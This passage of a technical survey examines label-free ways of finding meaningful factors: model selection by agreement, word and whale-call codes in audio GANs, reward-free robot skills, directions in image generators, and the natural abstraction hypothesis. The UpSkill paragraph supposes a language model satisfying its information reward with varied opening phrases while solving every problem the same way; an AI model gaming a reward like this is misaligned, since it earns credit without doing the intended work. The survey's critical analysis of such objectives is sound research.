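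Lin and colleagues proposed ModelCentrality, which compares the models using the FactorVAE score. That score normally requires labelled images, but they replaced the labels with another model's codes.

1. Take two trained models, $i$ and $j$. Generate images with model $j$, so that the code behind every image is known.
2. Pass these images through the recognition network of model $i$.
3. Calculate the FactorVAE score of model $i$ as if the codes of model $j$ were the true factors. Call the result $A_{ij}$.
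4. Repeat with the roles reversed and take the average, $B_{ij} = (A_{ij} + A_{ji})/2$.
5. Do this for every pair. The centrality of model $i$ is its average $B_{ij}$ with all the other models, and the model with the highest centrality wins.

Lin and colleagues tested this on 76 InfoGAN-CR models with various settings and on 40 FactorVAE models. The best-setting column gives the average across runs of the setting that did best when judged with labels.

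| Models trained on dSprites | Best setting, chosen with labels | UDR with Lasso | UDR with Spearman | ModelCentrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| FactorVAE | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

On 3D Teapots, a set of rendered teapots that vary in colour and orientation, ModelCentrality picked a model with a perfect score of 1.00, while the InfoGAN-CR setting tuned with labels averaged 0.82.

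Lin and colleagues describe this as beating selection with labels, which is true only in a narrow sense. ModelCentrality picks a single model, but the figures for selection with labels are averages that include the bad runs. Someone with labels could also pick the best model in the pool, which would score at least as well as ModelCentrality's choice. The result does show that agreement was a good sign of quality in these pools, which is a real advance on the training quantities that Locatello and colleagues tried.

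Labels may still have had some influence. The 76 models followed the same training schedule as the earlier experiments, whose settings Lin and colleagues had chosen using labelled scores. Each model also had five codes for the five factors.

### Do good models resemble one another?

ModelCentrality depends on the assumption that well-disentangled models are similar to one another. Lin and colleagues checked this by ordering the InfoGAN-CR models for dSprites by their labelled scores. The best models were close to one another, and the worst were unlike all the others. The pattern was much noisier for teapots.

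The assumption could fail if bad models also agree. Take ten models of data with two factors, where three have one code for each factor and seven mix the factors. Suppose two models have a similarity of 1 if their codes are the same and 0.5 if either mixes the codes of the other.

| The seven mixed models | Centrality of a good model | Centrality of a mixed model | ModelCentrality picks |
|---|---|---|---|
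| Each has a different mixture | 0.61 | 0.50 | A good model |
| All have the same mixture | 0.61 | 0.83 | A mixed model |

The method can select good models even when they are in the minority, provided that the bad ones fail in different ways. But if the architecture or the data leads most models to learn the same mixture, the method will rate those models highly and select one of them.

The dSprites results suggest that this did not happen there. It is more likely with photographs, some of which ClusterGAN grouped by background colour. If a whole pool of models did the same, they would agree closely with one another but hardly at all with the human labels. Agreement between models is evidence that they share a bias, but it doesn't show whether people share it too. On dSprites, that could be checked only against the labels.

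### A score for a single model

Zhu and colleagues proposed a selection method that needs no pool. Their Traversal Perceptual Length sums visual distances over every code's traversal, and the method selects the model with the lowest total. An image-recognition network measures the distances, as in their test on rendered rooms.

Zhu and colleagues tested the measure on 1,800 of the dSprites models that Locatello and colleagues had released. A lower total counts as better. The measure's rank correlation with the FactorVAE score was only 0.21, because some models had ignored one or more factors. A model that never changes a shape's orientation, for example, has less visual change to add up, so its total is misleadingly low. When Zhu and colleagues kept only the models with at least five active codes, the correlation rose to 0.60, and the correlation with DCI disentanglement rose from 0.44 to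 0.72. But five is the number of factors in dSprites, and a user with a new dataset would not know what minimum to set.

Zhu and colleagues also found that, on the β-TCVAE models, their measure agreed better than UDR with DCI disentanglement (0.79 against 0.55) and slightly better with the FactorVAE score (0.39 against 0.30). When they trained 30 of their own models on dSprites and kept the ten that the measure ranked highest, the average score was 0.842, compared with 0.835 for ten unselected models. The spread between runs fell from 0.069 to 0.042, so selection may have helped mainly by removing bad runs.

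Zhu and colleagues warn that the measure tends to favour blurry images, which contain less detail to change. It also gave a very low value to a code for colour saturation, a property that people can easily name, because the recognition network responds more to the content of an image. That network, VGG16, was trained on photographs with human labels. So although the selection needs no labels for the new dataset, its measure of visual similarity depends on labels that people gave to other images.

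### When the factors are not unique

All these selection methods assume there is one right set of factors to find. Lin and colleagues tested InfoGAN-CR on two cases where this is doubtful, starting with the orientation of a teapot.

The usual teapot images cover only some orientations and do not show the bottom of the pot. On these images, InfoGAN-CR learns separate codes for turning the pot sideways and tilting it, which raises its scores. When the data include every orientation, turns about fixed axes can't serve as independent controls, because a quarter turn about a vertical axis followed by a quarter turn about a horizontal one leaves the teapot in a different position from the same turns in the opposite order. One can instead use two angles for the direction the lid points and a third for how far the pot has turned about its own axis. But the first two angles must be measured from a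 reference direction, and the choice of that direction is geometrically arbitrary.

Lin and colleagues were surprised to find that InfoGAN-CR roughly learned a description of this kind, and that repeated runs produced approximately the same one, with the vertical as the reference direction. They suspected that the lighting was responsible, because the rendering program always placed a lamp overhead, which made the vertical visibly different from other directions. When they moved the lamp to a random position for each image, InfoGAN-CR no longer learned any consistent set of angles. FactorVAE failed in a similar way.

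Moving the lamp also added a new source of variation, so the images may have been harder to learn. Still, the result fits their explanation. With a fixed lamp, the agreement between runs depended on how someone had set up the lighting as well as on the teapot.

The other case is a set of 1,080 images of a white disc on a black background. Lin and colleagues placed the disc at 27 distances from the centre and 40 angles, and gave each model two codes, hoping that one would capture distance and the other angle. FactorVAE, InfoGAN and InfoGAN-CR all mixed distance and angle in their codes.

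InfoGAN's information term may even have discouraged it from learning one code for distance and another for angle. When the distance is zero, all 40 angles give the same image, so $Q$ cannot recover an angle code from it. Angle codes of -1 and 1 would also put the disc in the same place, so $Q$ could not tell them apart. A generator could avoid both problems by stretching the square of possible codes over the circular region without folding or tearing it, but each code would then affect both distance and angle. Its codes would be easier to recover than those of a generator that used separate codes for distance and angle.

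## Does the method find meaningful units in speech, whale calls and behaviour?

Researchers have also applied InfoGAN's information term to sound and used a closely related term to train simulated robots. Each use needs its own check on whether the codes mean anything. English has agreed units, such as words, which a listener can identify in a recording. Nobody has a list of units for sperm whale calls, and the simulated robots develop movements without examples to imitate.

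### Words from raw audio

*CiwGAN and fiwGAN* (Beguš, 2020) combined InfoGAN with WaveGAN, a GAN that generates sound waves. The generator outputs 16,384 numbers, which make about one second of audio. CiwGAN has a categorical code like the one InfoGAN used for digits, while fiwGAN has a binary code, so three bits give eight combinations and 13 give 8,192. Beguš hoped that each combination would stand for a word, and that a single bit might stand for something several words share, such as an [s]. Linguists have long described speech sounds with similar yes-or-no features.

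The training data were single words cut from TIMIT, a collection of American English recordings by more than 600 speakers. For the first experiment, Beguš chose five words (*oily*, *rag*, *suit*, *water* and *year*) and a code with five values. Each word occurred 630 to 650 times, which suits a code whose values are equally common.

After training, Beguš generated 100 recordings for each code value. A phonetically trained listener who did not know the details of the experiment wrote down what she heard. Beguš then matched each code to the word it produced most often. When two codes had the same most frequent word, he matched one of them to the word it produced more often than any other code did.

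| Word matched to the code | Outputs with that word | Most common other word |
|---|---|---|
| *rag* | 98% | None |
| *water* | 84% | *oily*, 10% |
| *suit* | 72% | *year*, 21% |
| *year* | 70% | *suit*, 12% |
| *oily* | 26% | *water*, 61% |

The average is 70%, compared with at most about 20% if codes and words were unrelated. The matching rule is generous, since the "oily" code in the last row produced *water* more than twice as often as *oily*. With further training, *oily* rose to 37% of that code's outputs. Some errors combined training words. For example, the "water" code sometimes produced *watery*, which was not in the data but joins *water* to the last vowel of *oily*.

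In an experiment with ten words and ten code values, nine of the words each had a code that produced that word 39% to 99% of the time. The tenth word, *rag*, had been the most successful in the first experiment, but here its best code produced it only about 20% of the time and mostly produced *dark*. A word's success therefore depends on which other words are in the data.

FiwGAN had the harder task of encoding eight words in three bits. Six of the words each had their own combination of bits, which produced the word 46% to 61% of the time. The other two, *water* and *like*, shared a combination.

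Beguš also trained a fiwGAN with a 13-bit code on all of TIMIT, which has 54,378 recordings of about 6,229 different words. He listened to the outputs of 70 of the code's 8,192 combinations. For 29 of them (41%), he heard mostly one recognisable word. Another 27 had a clear sound pattern, such as [s] and [p] followed by a vowel, but no definite word, and the other 14 were unclear. Some common words came from several combinations, including *is*, which came from three. This time Beguš was the only listener, and he knew what the experiment was meant to show.

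### Turning the code up

In the smaller experiments, Beguš set the active parts of the code to 2, although they had never been above 1 in training. He then tried higher values in the eight-word network, this time listening to the outputs himself. With the bits for *dark* set to 5, he heard *dark* in 93 of 100 outputs, and at 15 he heard it in all of them. *Ask*, *carry* and *water* also reached 100, and *greasy* reached 93. The code for *suit* produced 87 outputs with the right consonants but a different vowel.

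The noise variables never go beyond 1, so a code set to 15 probably outweighs them. The outputs at this setting were almost identical, so 100 successes are much weaker evidence than 100 varied recordings of *dark* would be. The technique is still useful for finding out what a code pushes the output towards. However, it cannot be used on the combination of three 0s, since 15 times 0 is 0, and high values produced unintelligible sound in the network trained on all of TIMIT.

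The evidence that single bits stand for speech sounds is weaker. *Ask*, *greasy* and *suit* all contain an [s], and their combinations all had the first bit on. The combination for *dark* did too, and its final [k] ended in an [s]-like noise in about 27% of the training recordings that Beguš checked. He calculated an 8.6% probability that four such words would share a bit value by chance. If only the three words with a true [s] count, the probability rises to 43%, because three words can occupy the eight combinations in 56 ways, ignoring order, and they share a value on some bit in 24 of these. Two combinations with the first bit off also produced [s]-like sounds in more than 40 of 100 outputs.

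A few outputs fit Beguš's interpretation better. The combination for *dark* occasionally produced *start*, as if the network had added an [s] to the front of the word. None of the eight training words contains the sequence [st].

### Why words?

Beguš argued that the codes came to represent words because words are the easiest thing for the recognition network to recover. This is plausible, but he did not test it against alternatives. Five equal bands of pitch would give as much mutual information as five words if the recognition network could recover them.

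People had also made words the natural choice by cutting the recordings at word boundaries, choosing equally common words, and providing the right number of codes. Beguš acknowledged that the cutting and the number of codes were supervised aspects of the model. The experiment on all of TIMIT is more impressive because its words varied greatly in frequency and there were about 2,000 more code combinations than words.

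The speech results also show that a recognition network need not share layers with the discriminator for its codes to be interpretable, since the two networks are separate in ciwGAN and fiwGAN. An ordinary GAN can learn interpretable controls even without the information term. Beguš had previously found noise variables in an ordinary WaveGAN that controlled whether the output contained an [s], and changing their values altered the loudness of the [s] almost in proportion. But researchers have to search all the inputs of an ordinary GAN to find such controls, whereas with the information term they know in advance which inputs to examine.

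### Sperm whale codas

Sperm whales exchange short series of clicks called codas, which they probably learn from one another. Biologists classify codas by the number of clicks and their rhythm. A "1+1+3" coda, for example, has two spaced clicks followed by three quick ones. Codas seem to help identify the whales that make them, but nobody knows what individual codas mean.

Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, trained a fiwGAN with five bits on 2,209 recorded codas. The dataset has about 22 types of coda, and they used the five most common, which all have four or five clicks. They reasoned that a generator that has only five bits to convey, and must produce codas that the discriminator classifies as real, should tie those bits to prominent properties of real codas. Those properties are then candidates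 for what carries meaning among whales.

To find out what a bit does, they treated the generator as an experiment, with the value of the bit as the dose of a drug. They drew 2,500 sets of noise variables and generated a coda from each. They then raised one bit in steps from -1 to 12.5, keeping the other bits at 0 and reusing the same noise. A program counted the clicks in every output. The effect of setting the bit to $t$ instead of a baseline $t_0$ is the difference between two averages:

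$$\tau(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i(t) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i(t_0)$$

Here $Y_i(t)$ is the number of clicks in the output from the $i$th set of noise variables, and $N$ is 2,500. The same calculation works for any property a program can measure.

Within the range used in training, several bits affected the number of clicks. At higher values, the effects of all but one levelled off. Beguš and colleagues took controlling the number of clicks to be that bit's main role, and repeated the analysis for other properties.

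| Bit | Main property in the generated codas | Did researchers already think it mattered? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average frequency of the clicks | No |
| 1 | Number of clicks, and how close and regular they are | Yes |
| 2 | None of those tested | |
| 3 | How much the frequency varies from click to click | No |
| 4 | None of those tested | |

Raising bit 1 produced codas with more clicks than any in the training data, and these clicks were closer together and more evenly spaced. Real whales' longer codas have the same tendency. The pattern also held among generated codas with equal numbers of clicks, so it was not just a side effect of fitting in more clicks. In a second network with six bits, a different bit mainly controlled the number of clicks.

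Beguš and colleagues argue that finding properties biologists already use makes the two new ones more credible. Finding the known properties does show that the method can pick out real structure in codas. But the bits have separate effects mainly at values the generator never received in training, where its output also becomes noisier. At the values used in training, their effects are mixed together, so the bits are a poor example of one-to-one correspondence. Beguš and colleagues do not claim that individual bits are identifiable, and they cite Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result.

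A feature that helps the generator convey its code may not matter to whales, because the generator learns from recordings and has no information about how whales respond to them. If some whales have lower-pitched clicks than others, for example, the generator could use frequency to convey a bit even if whales paid no attention to it. Beguš and colleagues state that their experiment establishes causes inside the model, not in whale behaviour.

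### What would show that whales use these properties?

*Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues, 2025) looked for the new properties in real codas. The generator study had prompted this work but was published after it. *WhAM* (2025), which introduces another model of whale calls, also traces the idea to the interpretation of a GAN. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues found codas with one peak in their frequency spectrum and codas with two, which they compared to the human vowels *a* and *i*. In some codas the peak also rose or fell from click to click, as in a diphthong, a vowel that changes as you say it. These patterns do not depend crucially on how the whales move, and probably come from resonance in air sacs in their heads.

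*The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two vowel types interact with the traditional coda types. This interaction suggests that frequency is part of the structure of the calls. It also qualifies the generator study's description of the vowel patterns as independent of coda type.

In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, the dolphin researcher Denise Herzing called the new pattern "well worth exploring". She also recalled that unfounded claims about dolphins in the 1960s and 1970s had held back research on their communication for a long time.

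The GAN therefore helped people find a real acoustic pattern, which is useful whatever the pattern means. Showing that the pattern matters to whales would require evidence from their behaviour. Researchers could play codas with the same clicks and rhythm but different frequencies, and check whether whales respond differently. They could also test whether one whale's "vowel" predicts the next whale's reply, after allowing for who is calling and where. If the pattern only identified the caller, it would still carry information, but would be more like the sound of a person's voice than a vowel.

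### Skills without a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions and learns from a numerical reward. Usually a person designs the reward, for example by giving points for distance run. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, replaced it with mutual information. The agent receives a code $\Omega$, acts for a while and ends in some state $s_f$, which might be a position on a grid. A second network, $q$, guesses the code from the starting state $s_0$ and the final state. The agent's reward is

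$$r = \log q(\Omega\,|\,s_0, s_f) - \log p(\Omega\,|\,s_0)$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing that code. On average this is the same lower bound that InfoGAN uses, with the agent and its surroundings in place of the generator. In one test the agent had 30 codes and moved around a grid on which random pushes sometimes knocked it off course. Different codes came to lead to different places.

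Rewarding recognisable final states can also discourage exploration. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) explains that when the agent reaches a new state, $q$ has not yet learned to connect that state with the code that led there. It therefore gives the code a low probability, and the agent gets a low reward.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, applied the idea to more complicated simulated bodies. Their method, known as DIAYN, rewards the agent in every state it visits and not only the final one:

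$$r_z(s) = \log q(z\,|\,s) - \log p(z)$$

Here $z$ is the code, or skill, and every skill is equally likely. With ten skills, the reward can reach 2.30, as with InfoGAN's ten-valued code. Gregor and colleagues' method could also learn how often to use each code. When Eysenbach and colleagues tested this, the agent soon used only a few skills, because it mostly practised those that were already distinctive.

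DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. This should push the skills apart, because a robot that moves at random near the area another skill covers will sometimes enter it, which makes the robot's own skill harder to recognise.

| Simulated body | Some of the skills it learned |
|---|---|
| Half cheetah, a flat two-legged runner | Running forwards and backwards at various speeds, flipping, falling over |
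| Hopper, with one leg | Balancing, hopping forwards and backwards, diving |
| Ant, with four legs | Jumping, walking along many kinds of curve |

People can name all of these skills, though no reward was designed to produce them. The skills were also somewhat useful. A second program that chose between them learned to get the half cheetah over hurdles faster than methods that started from scratch. But none of the ant's skills was walking in a straight line, which is probably the first skill a person would have chosen to teach it.

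### Distinguishable but useless

Eysenbach and colleagues warned that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable but not meaningfully different. The robot described earlier, which signalled its skill by the height of its foot, is an example. Suppose an ant with ten skills stands still and holds one leg at a slightly different angle for each skill. If $q$ can identify the skill from the angle, the ant gets the full reward of 2.30 at every step. Running in ten different directions would earn no more reward and would be harder to learn.

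This is partly because mutual information does not depend on distance. If every movement shrinks to a hundredth of its size but the skill behind it can be identified equally well, the mutual information is unchanged. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) found that such objectives tend to favour static skills, and *SCALAR* (2026) notes that the reward can saturate once a classifier separates the skills perfectly, so making them more different earns no further reward.

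InfoGAN has the same weakness, but its discriminator would penalise a generator that varied slant only slightly when real digits lean at many angles. DIAYN has no real movements to compare with the robot's, so it does not penalise a robot that hardly moves.

### Rewarding distance

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, proposed measuring how far apart states are by the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. Their method learns a map $\phi$ that gives each state a position, with the rule that one step in the simulation can cover a distance of at most 1 on the map. Each skill $z$ is a direction on the map, and the agent's reward is its progress in that direction:

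$$r(s,z,s') = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z$$

When these rewards are added up over an episode, the intermediate positions cancel, leaving only the distance between start and finish. For a direction of length 1, an ant that takes five steps to raise a leg can earn at most 5 in total, however long it holds the pose, while an ant that runs in one direction for 200 steps could earn up to 200.

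Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated tasks. METRA covered the most ground, or completed the most tasks, in most of the comparisons. It was also the only method that learned to travel when the agent controlled a four-legged robot or a humanoid and received only small camera images instead of its own coordinates. An earlier method that rewarded ordinary distance between states worked with coordinates but failed with images, where the distance between two sets of pixels means little.

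These results show that METRA solved the problem of robots standing still, but they are less informative about human concepts. For the moving robots, Park and colleagues mainly measured how much of the floor the robot covered, and for a simulated kitchen they counted successes on six tasks that people had defined beforehand. METRA also favours states that take the most steps to reach. A wave and a nod are different gestures to a person, but both are only a few steps from rest, so METRA is rewarded little for learning either. With discrete codes it did learn a backflip and a static pose, so it isn't limited to travel.

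### Did METRA really leave mutual information behind?

Park and colleagues presented METRA as a departure from mutual information. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argued that it had departed less than it seemed. They started from another lower bound on the information between a skill and a step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$I(S,S';Z) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\, e^{(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z'}\Big]$$

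The left-hand average is high when steps go in the direction of the skill that produced them. The right-hand average penalises steps that also fit randomly chosen skills $z'$. Zheng and colleagues showed that METRA learns its map by maximising a quantity very close to this bound, but rewards its agent with only the left-hand part. They called the missing part an "anti-exploration term" because including it discourages the agent from moving far.

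They then built a simpler method, contrastive successor features, which learns the map directly from the bound and uses the same partial reward. It performed about as well as METRA on most of six tasks. When they restored the reward's missing term in the ant task, so that the agent maximised mutual information alone, it failed to discover skills.

Whether the successful version counts as a mutual-information method depends partly on the definition, but in both accounts the agent's reward has to be something other than mutual information alone. The form of the bound also mattered. Replacing the product of step and skill with other formulas that estimate the same quantity ruined the results, much as changing the critic altered the representations in Tschannen and colleagues' image experiments.

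### People and language models choose the skills

Most recent work doesn't try to get human-like skills from the objective alone. DIAYN already had an option for adding human knowledge. Eysenbach and colleagues gave $q$ only the position of the ant's centre of mass, so raising a leg was no longer a good way to distinguish one skill from another. The ant then did better on a task of walking between waypoints. This needs no labels, but someone has to decide to use location and ignore posture.

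Examples of human or expert behaviour can supply the same kind of guidance. InfoGAIL, which extends InfoGAN to imitation, looks for codes that distinguish the different ways experts perform a task. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) trains a network on reference motions, then has the agent imitate them while discovering new skills. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses people's judgements to guide the search. According to *COLLIE* (2026), another method for guided discovery, such work aims to avoid unnecessary exploration. *SCALAR* uses a language model to propose skills that suit the task, so the human concepts come from what people have written.

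*UpSkill* (2026) applies the information objective to a language model. The model receives a code with each problem, and training rewards it both for making the code recoverable from its response and for giving an answer that passes an automatic check. The aim is to produce varied attempts, so that at least one of several is correct. This method could have the same weakness as DIAYN, since the model could reveal the code by using a different opening phrase for each one, then solve the problem the same way whatever the code. Counting how often at least one of several attempts succeeds is a good check on this, because changing the opening phrase would not help. But the codes could pass this test without any of them matching a method of reasoning that people would recognise.

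### Who decides what counts as a concept?

| Data | What the codes might match | Who or what decides | What would count against a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Words and speech sounds | Speakers of the language | Listeners hear different words for the same code |
| Whale codas | Properties that whales use to communicate | The whales, though researchers choose which properties to test | Whales respond in the same way when the property changes |
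| Robot movement | Actions that people name or find useful | The designer, and people who watch or use the robot | Observers cannot tell the skills apart, or the skills help with no task |

The three cases also differ in what an unmatched code means. When Beguš heard a clear sound pattern but no word, the code might still have stood for part of a word. In six of the combinations he tried on all of TIMIT, the same setting of four bits went with an initial [k], which linguists would count as a unit even though it is not a word. Bits 2 and 4 of the whale model might be meaningless, or they might control something nobody thought to measure, and we cannot tell which until someone proposes a property to test. An unnamed robot skill need not be an error, since the robot had no human movements to copy, and it may be useful for a task its designer did not have in mind.

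## Do large models arrive at human concepts without labels?

InfoGAN's codes have to be in place before training begins. Adding them to an existing large generator means retraining it, which is expensive, and the extra term in the objective may make its images worse. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, avoided both problems by searching a trained generator for meaningful controls without changing it.

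### Searching a finished generator

The noise variables of a plain GAN are coordinates in a space where every point gives an image. A direction in this space is a fixed recipe for changing all the noise variables together. Voynov and Babenko started with $K$ directions, $a_1, \dots, a_K$. At each step of training, the program generates an image from a random point $z$, moves a random distance $\varepsilon$ along one of the directions, and generates a second image. A network called the reconstructor receives both images and has to identify the direction and estimate the distance. Training adjusts the directions and the reconstructor to lower

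$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log R\big(k\,|\,G(z),\,G(z+\varepsilon a_k)\big) + \lambda\,|\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon|\Big]$$

where $R(k|\dots)$ is the probability that the reconstructor gives to the correct direction, $\hat\varepsilon$ is its estimate of the distance, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The generator's weights never change.

The left-hand term corresponds to InfoGAN's information term, since subtracting it from $\ln K$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the direction's index and the pair of images. Voynov and Babenko hoped that directions with easily distinguished effects would each change one factor, but the objective does not require this.

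Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision judged the results. For each direction, they saw traversals from ten starting points. They marked the direction as interpretable if it had the same effect every time and changed a single factor that was easy to understand. The table compares the learned directions with random ones.

| Generator trained on | Random directions: identified by the reconstructor | Random: judged interpretable | Learned directions: identified | Learned: judged interpretable |
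|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 6% | 88% | 47% |
| Anime faces | 85% | 0% | 99% | 26% |
| Celebrity faces | 60% | 29% | 90% | 30% |
| ImageNet photographs | 76% | 19% | 85% | 69% |

The anime faces are the clearest evidence so far that the information objective can be high even when people can't interpret the controls. The reconstructor identified the direction, out of 128, with 99% accuracy, which implies at least 4.7 nats of mutual information out of a possible 4.85. Yet about three quarters of the raters' verdicts on interpretability were negative. On celebrity faces, the learned directions were no more interpretable than random ones, although the reconstructor identified them much more easily.

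The settings also affected interpretability. On MNIST, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.25 left the reconstructor's accuracy at 88% but increased the share of interpretable directions from 27% to 47%. Without the distance term ($\lambda = 0$), some directions turned every image into the same one. On ImageNet, a search for 15 directions reached 99% accuracy, but only 30% of the directions were interpretable. A search for 120 reached 85% accuracy, and 69% were interpretable. Voynov and Babenko's explanation is that 15 directions are so easy to tell apart that training puts little pressure on them to separate the factors.

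The ImageNet generator's individual noise variables were already interpretable 66% of the time, so the search added little to the average there. It did find some directions that nobody had specified, including one that turned the background white and left the main object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used this direction to make training data for a program that finds the main object in a photograph, which was competitive with other programs that had the same amount of supervision. But a person had to look through the directions and recognise this one.

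### An information term for diffusion models

Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs for generating images from text. A diffusion model starts with an image of pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. Its latent variables are the noisy images at each step, which have as many numbers as the final image, so there is no short code to examine.

Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2023) added a short code to a diffusion model in *InfoDiffusion*. An encoder turns each training image into a code $z$, of 32 numbers in their comparisons on faces, and the denoising network receives this code at every step. A powerful denoising network can leave the code unused, just as a GAN's generator can, so they added a reward for mutual information between code and image.

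The reward does less than its name suggests. The objective already contains the VAE penalty, which includes the mutual information. If the reward has weight $\zeta$, this penalty becomes

$$(1-\zeta)\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]$$

Wang and colleagues set $\zeta$ to 1 because larger values made training unstable. At that setting, the objective no longer penalises information in the code, and the code carries information because this helps the network remove noise. A separate term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the overall distribution of codes close to the prior.

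On 3D Shapes, Wang and colleagues reported results for two versions of InfoDiffusion with the same information weight but different values of $\lambda$. One had a DCI disentanglement score of 0.34, the highest of any model in the comparison, and the other had the lowest, 0.11. Because both versions had the same information weight, the information reward can't explain the difference in their scores.

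On celebrity faces, the code held information about the labelled attributes, but a single number rarely captured an attribute well. Given one face with an attribute and one without, a simple classifier that used all 32 numbers would rank them correctly about 84% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues also looked for attributes that a single number could detect with at least 75% success, leaving out those that were easy to predict from others. They found only three, though the ordinary VAE had none.

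### Controls for text-to-image models

A text-to-image model can draw thousands of different monsters from the prompt "picture of a monster". In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for the main ways such pictures differ. They generated about 5,000 images from one prompt and converted them into lists of features with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these features varied most, and trained a small add-on to the image model for each direction. They showed examples of each direction's effect to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked it to name the direction.

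Nobody labels the monsters in this procedure, but CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, and the language model that supplies the names also learned from human writing. The method is unsupervised only in the sense that the user doesn't have to list the attributes. In a user study, people judged images made with the sliders to be more diverse than the plain model's in 72% of comparisons and more useful in 66%. These comparisons do not test whether each slider has one meaning.

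Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) objected in *ELROND* that SliderSpace organises an image model's variations according to a different model. Their method uses the image model alone. It takes two images from the same prompt, adds noise to one, and calculates how the numbers representing a word such as "elf" would have to change to move the denoised result towards the other image. After 10,000 such calculations, it looks for a smaller set of directions that explains the changes.

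To check this, Skierś and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on coloured shapes with known factors. For triangles, which varied in size and three colour components, the method correctly estimated four dimensions of variation, and 94% of the space it found overlapped with the true one. This is a good result, but the overlap measures the space as a whole and would be the same if every recovered direction mixed size with colour.

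Working with large models, Skierś and colleagues used another network to assess what had changed between pairs of images. The network classified the main change as one in the concept itself, rather than in the background or style, in 98% of pairs for the better version of ELROND and 94% for SliderSpace. Skierś and colleagues acknowledge that some directions may have no clear interpretation. *SCALEX* (2025) describes a related problem with several earlier methods for diffusion models, which find influential directions but need someone to inspect the images to work out what those directions mean.

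*Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (2026) returns to training the code and the generator together. It randomly combines parts of two images' codes and uses a discriminator to encourage realistic results. Recombination lowers the mutual information between parts of the code, so the method favours parts that vary independently. Independence is useful, but Locatello and colleagues' theorem applies to independent variables too.

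### The natural abstraction hypothesis

None of these methods explains why a learner would find the concepts that people use. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world itself favours certain concepts, so many kinds of learner, including people and neural networks, will converge on roughly the same summaries of their surroundings.

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth uses a forest to illustrate the idea. The exact position of every molecule in a tree has almost no predictable effect on anything far away, because noise in between wipes it out. A few facts about the tree do have predictable effects far away, and the concept "tree" summarises them. A system that has to predict distant things, and cannot track every molecule, should therefore end up with something like this concept.

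Wentworth also imagines a perfect simulation of the forest that tracks every molecule. It could predict anything about the trees, but no part of it would stand for "tree", so finding the trees in it would take a complicated translation. In many trained networks, by contrast, a single neuron or direction responds to trees.

| Question | What a "yes" requires | An example of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concept present? | Some decoder, however complicated, can recover it | A generator that ignores its code |
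| Does it have a simple location? | One unit or direction tracks it | The simulated forest |
| Can anyone tell which unit it is without labels? | Something other than labelled examples identifies the unit | Ten code values that each draw one digit, in an unknown order |

Mutual information bears on presence. The disentanglement scores mostly concern location, and they need labels to do so.

Wentworth, the hypothesis's best-known advocate, was mainly interested in whether networks would learn human values in this way, so that someone could build a system that pursues them. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values, but he did not think that having this representation would be enough to make a system pursue them. If the representation existed, he thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that further training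 on imperfect data about what people want would lead a system to use it. He put the chance of the whole path working in the short term at only about 10%.

### What a natural latent determines

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of the idea into a theorem. Take two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a variable $\Lambda$ that summarises something about them. $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

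$$P(X_1,X_2\,|\,\Lambda) = P(X_1\,|\,\Lambda)\,P(X_2\,|\,\Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda\,|\,X_1) = H(\Lambda\,|\,X_2) = 0$$

The left-hand condition, mediation, means that once you know $\Lambda$, the first part gives you no further information about the second. The right-hand condition, redundancy, means that you can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas in a sealed box comes close to meeting both. You can measure it in any reasonably large region, and once you know it, the details of the molecules in one region don't help you predict those in a distant region.

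Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different variables. If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's meets the mediation condition, then Bob's variable must determine Alice's. This is because Alice's variable can be recovered from either part alone, so it is information that the two parts share, and Bob's variable accounts for everything they share. Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's only if hers can be recovered from each part, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his variable.

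The theorem tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same majority. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first batch's majority is only 0.04 nats. The theorem then guarantees that, given the coin's bias, the average uncertainty about that majority is at most about 0.08 nats.

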